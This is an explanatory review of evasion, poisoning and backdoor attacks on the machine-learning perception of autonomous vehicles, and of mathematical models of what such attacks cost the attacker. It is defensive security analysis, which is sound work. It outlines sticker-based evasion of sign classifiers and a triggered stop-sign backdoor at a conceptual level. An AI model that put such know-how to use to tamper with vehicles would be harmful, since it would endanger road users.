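# Evasion and poisoning attacks on machine learning in autonomous vehicles, and models of what they cost the attacker

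## How driving systems use machine learning and how they can be attacked

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. Much of that software is machine learning. Engineers give a model many examples and adjust its internal parameters until its outputs match the right answers, rather than writing rules for, say, what a pedestrian looks like. Such models handle ordinary scenes well but can fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them. Two kinds of attack exploit this weakness. An evasion attack alters a trained model's inputs so that it errs, without changing the model. A poisoning attack alters the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants.

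The engineering body SAE ranks vehicle automation from Level 0, where a human does everything, to Level 5, where the system drives the entire trip. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (Qayyum, Usama and colleagues, 2019) gives lane keeping combined with adaptive cruise control as an example of Level 2. At Level 4, the system performs all the driving tasks. Waymo opened a Level 4 ride-hailing service in Austin, Texas, in March 2025, while Tesla sells a system that drives the whole route but requires a human to watch and step in (Nebot and Berrio Perez, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). A supervising driver may catch an error, such as a misread sign, that a driverless car would act on.

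### From sensors to steering

The classical design is a chain of modules. As a car approaches a junction with a stop sign, its cameras record colour images, which carry most of the meaning in a scene (signs, lane markings, traffic lights) but degrade in low light. LiDAR, a laser scanner, sends out infrared pulses and builds a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional points with precise distances. Radar uses radio waves to measure range, speed and angle. It works in fog and rain but has lower resolution. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) places a processing step directly after the sensors, where software filters, synchronises and calibrates the raw data and, in many vehicles, combines it.

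The next stage, perception, turns sensor data into objects, lanes and signs. A camera model typically outputs a list of detections, each with a box around the object, a class such as "stop sign" and a confidence score. A LiDAR model outputs boxes in three dimensions. The vehicle has to combine the information from its sensors, and Khan, Islam and Hasan, in *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on perception, distinguish two ways of doing so. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data before a model extracts features from it. Late fusion runs a separate model on each sensor's data and then pairs the results, for instance when a LiDAR box projected onto the image overlaps a camera box by more than a set threshold. Fusion guards against the failure of one sensor, but an attacker can target the rule that settles disagreements between sensors. Fusion may help little with the stop sign, because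 LiDAR and radar detect a plate on a pole and the camera supplies nearly all the information about what is painted on it.

The prediction module forecasts where other road users will be over the next several seconds. The planning module uses those forecasts, the vehicle's position and often a detailed map to choose a path and a speed. The control module converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking commands.

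Khan and colleagues point out that each module relies on the output of the one before it, so a perception error can pass through later modules and cause sudden braking or a collision. This does not always happen, because other information can make up for the error. If the map already records a stop sign at the junction, the planner may stop the car whatever the camera model outputs. Researchers therefore distinguish an error in one model's output from a system-level effect, which is a change in how the vehicle drives.

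### Replacing the chain with a learned driver

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the interfaces between modules in modular driving systems as brittle, because developers tune perception to score well on detection measures that relate only weakly to good planning, and the planner works from simplified summaries that discard much of the sensor data. End-to-end driving aims to avoid these problems by training the whole mapping, from sensor data to a driving action or planned path, for the final driving task. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla moved to a single network of this kind with version 12 of its software in 2024.

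Many end-to-end systems still compute object positions, maps or occupied space along the way, as Guan and colleagues stress, but developers train these intermediate results to serve the plan. Some also keep a conventional system in reserve. NVIDIA runs an end-to-end model beside a rule-based one and switches to the rules when confidence in the model drops. This is a sensible protection against unfamiliar scenes, but perhaps a weaker one against attackers, who can design inputs that make a model give wrong outputs with high confidence.

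Vision-language-action models add language to the driving system. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives their general form as a = H(F(x)). The input x consists of camera images, LiDAR points, written instructions and the vehicle's own state. F is a large vision-language model that combines these inputs into one internal representation, and H turns that representation into an action a, such as a series of waypoints. In a single-system design, the large model produces the action itself. In a dual-system design, it reasons slowly about the scene and guides a faster planner, which can enforce physical and safety limits.

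A car's design affects what an attack has to achieve. In a modular car, the attacker can target a sign classifier, which chooses from a small set of possible answers. An end-to-end car may have no such component, in which case the attacker has to change the planned path. An attack that works against a sign classifier therefore may not work against an end-to-end car.

### Where the training data comes from

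Academic work relies on public datasets such as KITTI and nuScenes, which contain recorded sensor data from real roads. Companies also publish data, such as an open NVIDIA dataset of more than 1,700 hours of driving mentioned by Nebot and Berrio Perez. Commercial developers, however, increasingly train on recordings from their customers' cars. Tesla uses data from a fleet of millions of vehicles and treats the moments when drivers intervene as a training signal. Rivian, an American maker of electric vehicles, fits its cars with a recorder that uploads only events it selects as important. The company then retrains the model and sends it back to the cars over the air. Simulators provide examples of dangerous situations that fleets seldom record.

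Developers also get data and finished models from suppliers. Training a large network is expensive, so many developers outsource it or start from a pre-trained model published by someone else. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) identified this supply chain as a security risk, because the customer receives a network whose training it did not observe.

For an attacker who wants to poison training data, these routes differ mainly in access. A public dataset is easy to reach, but the attacker cannot be sure that any car maker trains on it. Fleet recordings certainly feed a commercial model, but the recorder would have to select the attacker's material, which would then have to pass the developer's curation. Working through a supplier could give the attacker the most control, but that position is the hardest to obtain.

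### One stop sign, three attacks

Suppose an attacker wants cars to treat a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the model's input, such as a road sign, without changing the model itself. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) cites an experiment in which researchers misled a sign classifier with black and white stickers. The attack can be written as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that f(x + δ) = t, where f is the model, x is the image of the sign and t is the wrong label the attacker wants. Many studies instead fix a perturbation budget, a limit ε on the size of δ, and measure how often an attack succeeds within it. A change to a digital image can be too faint for a person to notice. A physical attack, made through the real scene or the sensor, is harder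 because one fixed pattern must work at different distances and angles, in changing light and through an imperfect camera.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training, and the attacker does not need to go near the junction. The simplest version is label flipping, in which the attacker adds pictures of stop signs labelled "speed limit" to the training set. Enough of these pictures will make the model worse at recognising stop signs everywhere, so the developer's routine accuracy tests are likely to reveal the attack. Targeted poisoning is harder to detect because it aims to change the model's output for only a few chosen inputs. If the developer does its own labelling, the attacker has to use clean-label poisoning, which subtly alters pictures that keep their correct labels.

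A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an attacker adds training pictures of stop signs that bear a particular sticker and labels them "speed limit". The trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly and passes its tests, but when someone puts that sticker on a real stop sign, the model outputs a speed limit. Gu and colleagues built such a classifier for US street signs. After they retrained the network for another task, the trigger still cut its accuracy by 25% on average.

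The evasion attack and the backdoor both look like a sticker on a sign to a passer-by, but they require different work from the attacker. For evasion, the attacker has to find a pattern that exploits the model as it stands. A backdoor's trigger can be almost anything, because the model learned to respond to it during training, but the attacker must control both the training data and the input at the time of use. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require both.

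### What the attacker wants and knows

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) sorts attacks by three goals. An attacker may mislabel an object, so that the car reads a stop sign as a speed limit, hide an object, so that perception outputs no sign at all, or create one, so that the car brakes for a sign or pedestrian that does not exist. An attacker's options also depend on the sensor. Khan and colleagues associate camera attacks with errors of meaning, LiDAR attacks with errors of geometry and radar attacks with errors of motion. Causing one specific wrong label is a stricter condition than causing any wrong label, so the success rates of the two kinds of attack are not comparable.

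Studies also differ in how much they assume the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with full knowledge (often called "white-box") has the model's architecture, its parameters and perhaps its training data, and can calculate directly how each pixel affects the output. An attacker with partial knowledge ("grey-box") might have the architecture but not the parameters. An attacker with no knowledge ("black-box") has two main options. The first is to query the model, sending it single inputs and observing the responses; NIST reports that recent methods usually need fewer than 1,000 queries. The second is to build a substitute model, devise an attack against it and hope that the attack transfers to the real target.

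NIST calls attacks made without knowledge of the system the most practical, and treats attacks with full knowledge mainly as a way to test the worst case. A thousand queries is a small number for an online service that answers automatically, but it could be a large number for a car if each query means presenting a physical scene to the vehicle and watching what it does.

### What an attack costs

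Attacker cost is everything an attack consumes or risks, and money is often a minor part of it. Attacker effort is the part that consists of work: time, skill and the number of tasks to complete. The components of cost differ in importance between evasion and poisoning attacks.

| Component | Evasion on the stop sign | Poisoning of the sign classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Money and equipment | From a printed sheet to specialised optics | Often little beyond a computer |
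| Computing | Searching for a pattern that works | Preparing samples and testing them on a substitute model |
| Queries | Many, if the attacker lacks knowledge of the model | Few or none before training |
| Time | Development, then a visit to each sign | Development, then a wait until the developer retrains |
| Skill | From placing a poster to aiming a laser | Understanding of how the model learns |
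| Access | A public road | A route into a dataset, a supplier or a fleet's recordings |
| Exposure | Witnesses and roadside cameras | Traces in accounts, files or contracts |

An attacker can trade one component for another. Someone without inside knowledge can make up for it with more queries, computing or time, so a study that assumes full knowledge without counting the effort of getting it leaves out part of what the attack requires. An attack with a high success rate can also be expensive and impractical. Chakraborty and Chen cite laser attacks that work well in experiments but need equipment costing about $10,000, which is awkward to carry and easy to see on the street. A picture of a road object can be made with a printer and can pass for an advertisement.

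A single figure for "the cost" of an attack also mixes the cost of developing it once with the cost of each use. Security evaluators of smartcards, such as bank cards, have separated the two for years. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, calls them "identification" and "exploitation". Identification is the effort to create an attack and demonstrate that it works, and it produces a script. Exploitation is the effort of a different attacker who follows the script against another copy of the device. Evaluators rate time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment for both phases and add up the points. A task that takes less than a week earns two points in identification but four in exploitation, presumably because a delay protects the device better if every later attacker faces it than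 if only the first one does.

If developing an attack costs D and each use costs u, then n uses cost D + n × u in total, or D/n + u each. With invented figures, an attack that takes $50,000 to develop and $20 to repeat costs $50,020 if the attacker uses it once and $70 per use over a thousand uses. Cars of one model often run the same software, which favours the attacker because a pattern that fools one car may fool the rest. Over-the-air updates can raise the attacker's costs, since a retrained model may resist the old pattern and oblige the attacker to pay at least part of D again. In discussing the split between development and use, ENISA cautions that free sharing of the script is a worst case and that rival criminal groups may well keep their methods to themselves.

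Defenders want these figures because risk depends on likelihood as well as harm. NIST defines risk by how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be, while Chakraborty and Chen use the word only for the likelihood that somebody will use an attack in real life. Under both definitions, cost affects risk by changing the likelihood of an attack. The development cost affects whether anyone will produce the attack, and the cost per use affects how far it could spread once a method is public. Defences also act on the two costs separately. Retraining the model raises the development cost, and inspecting road signs raises the cost per use.

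The likelihood of an attack depends on the attacker's motive and alternatives as well as the cost. For example, a person who wants cars to run a stop sign can remove the sign. Evidence from another field suggests that attackers choose easier methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images without using optimisation.

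## What surveys of the research say about attacks and their cost

Reviews that collect and classify published attacks on driving systems show fairly clearly which attacks exist and how their inventors tested them. They contain much less information about cost, which the reviewers either left out or estimated by judgement.

### Reviews of attacks on driving systems

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 papers on attacks on perception, published between 2019 and 2025 and selected from 124 candidates. They found 20 methods of attack. Two attacks count as different methods if they use a different medium (a printed pattern, a solid object or a false signal), target a different part of perception or exploit a different physical principle. Projecting an image onto a road sign and putting a sticker on it are therefore separate methods, although both mislead sign recognition.

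In 41 of the 48 papers, the attack changes what the sensors receive. Seven papers contain attacks on later processing and six contain attacks on fusion, with some papers in more than one group. Only three deal with poisoning. The small number of papers on fusion matters for cost because researchers who have fooled one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy. If fusion works, an attacker has to deceive several sensors together, which should take more equipment and skill. Khan and colleagues found no evidence in these papers that the recommended fusion would stop the attack, so it is unclear how much it would add to the attacker's cost.

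They also link an attack's cost to how it is carried out and how much knowledge it assumes. Camera attacks mostly use physical objects such as altered signs, and most studies that assume no knowledge of the model are about cameras. LiDAR and radar attacks mostly interfere with the sensor's signal and tend to assume full knowledge. Khan and colleagues conclude that attacks through physical objects are more accessible and easier to scale. This is plausible, but they did not measure cost or include it among the seven properties they recorded for each paper.

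The claim that attackers need knowledge of the model also has exceptions. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists a LiDAR attack that was designed without any. Researchers may assume full knowledge in a paper simply because they had access to the model.

Khan and colleagues' own demonstration shows how a study can leave out cost. They proposed an attack that would deceive a camera and a LiDAR at once, and tested it by editing recorded data to contain what the two sensors would register if the attack worked. They acknowledge that this does not establish physical feasibility. The test concerns a weakness in the fusion model, so the price of the equipment and the work of coordinating it remain unknown.

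Shen and colleagues reviewed 53 papers from 2017 to 2021. They excluded work that altered digital images without arguing that the change was feasible on a road, so their counts cover attacks that researchers had already adapted to driving. Of these attacks, 63.0% changed the physical scene, 27.8% interfered with a sensor and 11.1% worked through software or the training process. Only one paper involved a backdoor. Both reviews found very little on poisoning, but they are not independent because the years they cover overlap.

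Shen and colleagues also found that 66.7% of the attacks assumed full knowledge of the system, 24.1% partial knowledge and 9.3% none. Most of the studies therefore start from information that an outsider might have to buy, steal or work out. Only 25.4% of the studies tested the effect on the vehicle's driving. The others measured errors in a single component, which the rest of the system may correct. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack on camera detection could succeed up to 98% of the time without affecting object tracking. In such a case, the cost of fooling the detector would be a poor guide to the cost of changing the car's behaviour.

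Gupta and Passerone come closest to rating cost. They identify eight kinds of attack on vision systems, including theft of the model and of its training data, and compare the access and capability each requires. They rate the capability needed to attack a camera as low, a LiDAR as medium and a radar as medium to high. Evasion can require only low to medium capability, and an attacker can repeat it elsewhere with cheap materials. Poisoning generally requires privileged access to data or to the training process. Lowering a model's overall accuracy typically requires broader access than causing errors on a few chosen inputs, because a small number of well-chosen samples may be enough to cause those errors.

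Gupta and Passerone also point out that one attack can lower the cost of another. Stealing a model is difficult at first, but an attacker who has the copy can develop an evasion attack against the original at lower cost. Any list that estimates the cost of each attack separately misses this effect.

Their ratings are still judgements, and a rating such as "low" could cover a wide range of sums. They propose a common benchmark in which researchers would report the attacker's knowledge and access, the perturbation budget, the success rate and the number of queries. The benchmark does not include the money, working time or skill an attack requires.

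### How often researchers count the cost

The fullest count of how researchers treat cost covers machine-learning security in general. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues went through about 1,550 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. (An attacker with full knowledge of a model calculates gradients to find an evasion attack.) Two of the team read each paper independently, answered 12 questions about it and compared their answers.

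Researchers never mention cost in 27% of the papers, mention it without measuring it in about 16%, and try to measure it in 57%. Measurements became more common over time, appearing in fewer than 30% of the 2019 papers but more than 60% of those from the following two years.

The 57% probably overstates how much anyone knows about attackers' costs. Apruzzese and colleagues counted any measurement of cost, including the performance a system loses when its owner adds a defence, so the figure mixes the attacker's costs with the defender's. They single out three papers that price an attack in money. In one, researchers fooled object detectors with light from commercial projectors, some of which sell for a few hundred dollars. In the other two, the queries cost a few dollars at the rates of commercial services.

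Those are prices of things an attacker can buy. Apruzzese and colleagues say that researchers who measure cost often overlook the attacker's time and expertise. Leaving these out can change which attack ranks lowest in cost. In an evasion contest they analysed, the query counts did not show how much work the entrants had done. They suggest estimating the time spent on an attack's code from the programmers' dated record of changes, but admit that this is imperfect. For an attack on a car, it would also miss the hours spent in a workshop or on a test track.

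The 88 papers cover many uses of machine learning, so these percentages are not specific to driving research. But nothing in the reviews of driving research suggests that it does better.

Apruzzese and colleagues found that attack costs are also hard to compare because researchers use the same words for different degrees of knowledge. A "white-box" attacker knows the model and its training data in one paper but lacks the training data in another, and a third paper calls nearly the same attacker "grey-box". Most papers also describe only what the attacker knows about the model, although a real attacker faces a whole system. Someone with a complete copy of a car's sign detector may still not know how the software prepares the camera image or combines the detector's result with other sensors. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using these labels and state what the attacker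 knows about each component. An analyst could then estimate the price of each piece of knowledge.

### From cost to likelihood and risk

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that it should also include the costs to attacker and defender, and they propose a procedure for using these costs.

| Step | What the analyst weighs | Result |
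|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker's benefit against the attacker's cost | Likelihood of the attack |
| 2 | Likelihood against the damage the attack would do | Risk |
| 3 | Risk against the cost of a countermeasure | Whether to build the countermeasure |

An attack is "very likely" if its benefit is high and its cost is low, "unlikely" if its benefit is low and its cost is high, and "likely" in the mixed cases. The later steps work the same way. A cheap defence against a high risk is worth building, an expensive defence against a low risk is not, and other combinations are a matter for discussion.

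Suppose the attacker needs only a printed pattern to alter the stop sign, so the cost is low. The benefit depends on the attacker. A prankster gets some amusement, whereas someone who wants to discredit a car maker may value a widely reported crash highly. The first step can therefore give two likelihoods for the same attack. The possible damage is severe in both cases, since a car that misses the sign may drive into crossing traffic. Benefit and damage need separate estimates because, as Apruzzese and colleagues stress, an attacker's gain need not equal the victim's loss.

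The procedure ranks threats but does not give their probabilities. It also has no rule for separating low costs from high ones. It seems easiest to apply to crime for profit, where an analyst can estimate the benefit from what criminals earn. Attacks on cars may bring in no obvious income, which makes the first step harder even with a precise figure for cost.

Cost in this procedure also depends on the attacker's alternatives. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt that anyone would use a sophisticated attack if the defender could stop it with a simple rule, or if a simpler attack would achieve the same goal. They ask researchers who propose a new attack to consider it from the attacker's point of view.

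They still think it appropriate for researchers to study the worst case, an attacker with full knowledge of the system, and equally reasonable for companies, which have to pay for security tests, to deal with common threats first. Full knowledge is sometimes easy to get. The code of openpilot, a driver-assistance system, is public, and researchers have used it to develop attacks. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker also does not depend on keeping its design secret.

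Apruzzese and colleagues complain that reviewers sometimes reject a paper because its defence addresses less informed attackers, who are the more likely threat in practice. One of their own reviewers argued, sensibly, that it is reasonable to design a defence for attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on one that works only while attackers do not know what it is. Apruzzese and colleagues also want researchers who assume a state-backed attacker to say so openly, since even states have limited resources.

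### What companies think, and what they can do instead

Companies have shown less concern than researchers about attacks on machine learning, according to studies that Apruzzese and colleagues summarise. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues surveyed 28 companies and found that most participants did not know how to respond to such attacks, and that poisoning was their main worry. In 2022, Bieringer and colleagues reported that a third of the developers they interviewed felt insecure about the attacks, and that most did not understand enough to secure a system in production. The same year, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?"

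Some of this is due to unfamiliarity, but informed people can hold the same view. In a public exchange in July 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no recognisable mark in common, rather than calculating an adversarial input. Berlin expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if anyone used them at scale.

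Apruzzese and colleagues observe that companies worry about large numbers of attacks, while researchers often imagine a subtle attacker. Berlin's argument applies only partly to cars, because a single successful attack could kill someone and a car maker cannot block a pattern until somebody realises that it caused the error.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) express the sceptical view as a calculation in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. A robust model, which an attacker cannot easily mislead, usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training it can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary model. In the survey of 28 companies, only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models.

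Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the amount by which the robust model's accuracy is lower, and p the share of inputs that come from attackers. The calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacked inputs no more often than on others. If all errors are equally serious, the two models perform equally well when z = A × p. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

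If training adds D to the cost of each prediction, the robust model saves money only when an error costs more than D / (A × p − z). If z is as large as A × p, the robust model never saves money.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that errors caused by an attacker may cost more than ordinary ones. If they cost r times as much, the starting equation gives a break-even point of z = r × p × A / (1 − p + r × p). Suppose, with invented figures for a car, that one input in a million comes from an attacker and that the resulting error costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. A model with 95% accuracy could then give up just under 0.1 percentage points of accuracy and still break even. The result depends heavily on p, which none of these studies measured for cars, and on r, which may be smaller in driving than in fraud because an ordinary failure to detect a stop sign can also kill.

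Raff and colleagues also rate attacks by how realistic they are for an average company. They rate evasion as "realistic" when the attacker has partial or no knowledge, but "impractical" with full knowledge, because someone with that much access probably has easier ways to do harm. They rate poisoning as "unrealistic" with partial or no knowledge and "impractical" with full knowledge. The ratings are their own judgements and conflict with the fears of the companies in the 2020 survey.

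For most companies, they recommend cheaper measures outside the model. Against poisoning, a developer can cryptographically sign each item of data and its label, so that any later change is detectable. The attacker then has to alter the material before it reaches the labellers or get a job as a labeller. Against evasion, a company can restrict who may use the model, add handwritten rules, retrain regularly so that old attacks stop working, and carefully check a random sample of predictions. Checking the sample also puts an upper bound on the plausible value of p.

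Several of these defenses would suit a car maker, but not all. A signature does not help if the attacker has altered the real scene before a customer's car records it. A car maker also cannot restrict who puts things in front of its cameras, whereas an online service can restrict its users by requiring a credit card. Rules written by hand, such as one that compares a detected sign with the map, are more promising.

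Raff and colleagues also list exceptions, and cars may be among them. They consider robust models most useful after a data theft, or when customers receive the model itself, as with antivirus software, and a determined attacker can take it apart. Car buyers likewise receive the car's computer, although extracting the model could take considerable skill. Raff and colleagues add that adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest route for attackers if companies improve only their ordinary security. They have no case study of a vehicle, so their advice for the average company is weak evidence about car makers.

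### Why a count of papers is not a count of threats

The reviews cover more evasion attacks than poisoning attacks, but this reflects what researchers chose to study and managed to publish, so it doesn't show that evasion is the greater threat. Shen and colleagues found that half of all the attacks changed the surface appearance of objects, which they thought was probably because researchers could adapt them directly from earlier work on digital images. They also attributed the shortage of whole-vehicle tests to what is practical for researchers, since a suitable vehicle can cost $250,000.

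Researchers also choose topics in response to what other people are discussing. Apruzzese and colleagues saw the share of poisoning papers rise in 2021 and suspected that the cause was the 2020 survey in which companies named poisoning as their main worry. If so, the rise reflects the survey's influence and isn't evidence of what attackers were doing.

The rules for selecting papers also affect what a survey finds. A review limited to perception will contain few attacks on planning, however feasible they are. Conferences tend to favour new attacks over unoriginal ones that work, and failed attacks are harder to find in print. Apruzzese and colleagues praise researchers who report failures, because a weak attacker's failure helps show what an attack requires.

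Khan and colleagues attribute the small number of published fusion attacks to expensive hardware, the difficulty of synchronising several deceptions and the need for expertise in signal processing, machine learning and automotive engineering. An attacker would face much the same obstacles, so the shortage of papers can give some indication of what these attacks cost. An attacker does not need the closed tracks, safety drivers and reproducible results that researchers need, but does have to avoid getting caught.

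## Mathematical models of attacker cost

Reviews of attacks on driving systems seldom quantify the attacker's cost, but theorists have modeled it mathematically since 2004, first for spam and later for other problems, including fraud and filters for banned images. None of these models was designed for cars, but they are still useful there because a formula has to list the quantities that determine the cost, which makes it easier to see what is missing.

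### A price for each change

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an attacker. A message is a list of features, such as whether it contains a given word. Changing feature i from x_i to x_i′ costs the attacker W_i(x_i, x_i′), and the total cost of changing message x into x′, W(x, x′), is the sum of these costs. If the changed message gets past the classifier, the attacker gains ΔU, the difference in value between a delivered message and a blocked one.

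The filter in their study adds up a score from a message's features and blocks the message if the score is over a threshold. The excess over the threshold is the gap. The attacker then has to solve this problem:

minimise W(x, x′), subject to score(x) − score(x′) ≥ gap(x)

The attacker disguises the message only if W(x, x′) is less than ΔU. Choosing the best set of changes is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But Dalvi and colleagues got close to the best answer in half a second or less per email by rounding the scores.

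The model was tested on a collection that included 481 spam messages. Adding a word cost the attacker 1 and a delivered message was worth 20, so the attacker gained only by adding fewer than 20 words. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. A filter that took the attacker's best strategy into account missed 93. When the attacker could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the second filter missed 164. The results therefore depended a good deal on which changes the attacker could make, as well as on what those changes cost.

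The second filter did well partly because it used the correct costs. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each player knows the other's costs and gains, and that the attacker knows the filter's parameters. They admit that this is unlikely in practice, though they think each side could make a rough guess. The model also leaves out the attacker's cost of getting this knowledge, as does most research on attacks against cars.

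When Dalvi and colleagues let the filter and the attacker keep responding to each other, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Once the filter had learned to discount certain words, the attacker stopped using them, and after the next round of training those words worked again. An attack that stops working after a car maker retrains its model may therefore work again after a later update.

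### Finding a cheap attack without knowing the model

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, drop the assumption of perfect knowledge. Their attacker can send any input to the classifier and see whether it comes back as malicious or innocent, and starts with one example of each. An adversarial cost function a(x) gives the cost to the attacker of using input x. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any input that gets through:

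MAC(c, a) = min a(x) over all x for which c(x) = 0

Here c is the classifier and 0 is the label "innocent". Lowd and Meek mostly use a linear cost function, a(x) = Σ a_i |x_i − b_i|, where b is the attacker's ideal input and a_i is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. In spam filtering, b is the message with the best sales pitch.

Suppose a linear classifier's score must fall by 6 before the label changes. Each unit of change in feature A lowers the score by 3, and each unit of change in feature B lowers it by 1, so the attacker needs 2 units of A or 6 units of B. If every unit costs 1, changing A costs 2 and changing B costs 6. If the cost of A rises to 5 per unit, changing A costs 10, so changing B costs less.

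The classifier is the same in both cases and is more sensitive to A. For continuous features, Lowd and Meek show that the attacker should change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to price. The ratio for A is 3 at the first price and 0.6 at the second, while the ratio for B is always 1. The two features are equally good for the attacker when A costs 3 per unit. If changing A required special optics and changing B required a printer, a defender who tested only the model's sensitivity would focus on the wrong feature.

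An attacker who does not know the weights has to infer them from queries. Lowd and Meek study when a polynomial number of queries is enough, meaning a number that grows like a fixed power of the problem size rather than exponentially. For n = 100 features, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ has 31 digits. If a linear classifier has continuous features and the cost function is linear, polynomially many queries are enough to find an evasion whose cost is as close to the minimum as the attacker likes. If the features are yes-or-no, even determining whether a given feature can affect the label is NP-complete, which means very hard in the worst case. The attacker can still find an evasion that costs at most twice the minimum if every change has the same cost.

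Some classifiers have no such shortcut. Lowd and Meek describe one that accepts exactly two inputs. The attacker is given the higher-cost input, but it doesn't help them find the lower-cost one, so they have to guess or try an exponential number of inputs.

They also ran the method against two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The typical evasion cost 11% to 17% more than the minimum, and the worst one cost 50% more. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a feature that changed the label (16.3% of runs against one filter and 27.6% against the other). The median number of queries ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker tried.

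Those queries are not counted in a(x), so an evasion that took 261,000 queries to find has the same cost as an identical one that took 9,000. The cost function covers what the smartcard evaluators call exploitation, and the queries belong to identification. For a car, identification could be the larger part of the cost. At one minute per query, 9,000 queries would take 150 hours and 261,000 would take about six months without a break. The guarantees for linear classifiers also do not apply to the neural networks that cars use.

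### The size of a change as its cost

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) observe in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that researchers largely replaced cost functions with mathematical distances after they discovered adversarial examples in computer vision. These distances limit how much the attacker can change an image.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes two common ways to measure this. Let d(x, x′) be the distance between the original input and the altered one, ε the perturbation budget, y the right answer, and L a loss that grows as the model's output gets worse.

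- Worst error within a budget: the average over inputs of max L(f(x′), y), where d(x, x′) < ε
- Smallest change that causes an error: the average over inputs of min d(x, x′), where f(x′) ≠ y

The distance is usually an ℓp norm. For an image, the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixel values, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Each norm gives a different answer in the example with features A and B.

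| Attack | Units of A | Units of B | Cost at prices 1 and 1 | Cost at prices 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest by ℓ1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Smallest by ℓ2 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Smallest by ℓ∞ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 9 |
| B only | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All four attacks lower the score by exactly 6. The attack that changes only B makes the largest change in the table by every norm, but it is the cheapest at the second set of prices.

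The choice of norm matters for real networks too. *Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a system for testing robustness, reports results for ten image classifiers from a public benchmark. Their robustness was on average 12.3 percentage points lower when measured across several norms than under ℓ∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower under whichever norm was worst for the model. A model that withstands attacks limited in one norm may therefore have little protection against attacks limited in another.

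The size of the smallest harmful change is usually too hard to compute exactly, whatever the norm. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since the smallest change can be no larger than the one the attack used. If an attack fails, harmful inputs may still exist that the search did not find, as *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Attack tests therefore tend to make a model look more robust than it is.

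Certification proves that a model is locally robust. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define a model F as locally robust at x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. The proof gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest harmful change, while the best known attack gives an upper bound. Such proofs can be slow. One leading method needed up to five minutes per input to settle as many as 80% of cases on a small network, although faster, rougher methods exist for networks trained with certification in mind.

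Neither bound is expressed in money or hours. To convert ε into a cost, an analyst would need to know how much money or time each change takes, and an attacker on the road cannot set pixel values directly.

### Whether small changes are what limits an attacker

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that real attackers have no reason to keep their changes small. They found well over fifty papers on defences that set much the same task, in which the attacker receives a random input and may alter it by at most ε. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, but found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match, for instance, can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers do not mind.

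Gilmer and colleagues use the stop sign as one of their main cases. Making a subtle adversarial sign takes effort and expertise, and the attack may not transfer to the model in the car. Knocking the sign over is easier, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and removes the sign in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a sign classifier is worth having if it resists tiny changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs.

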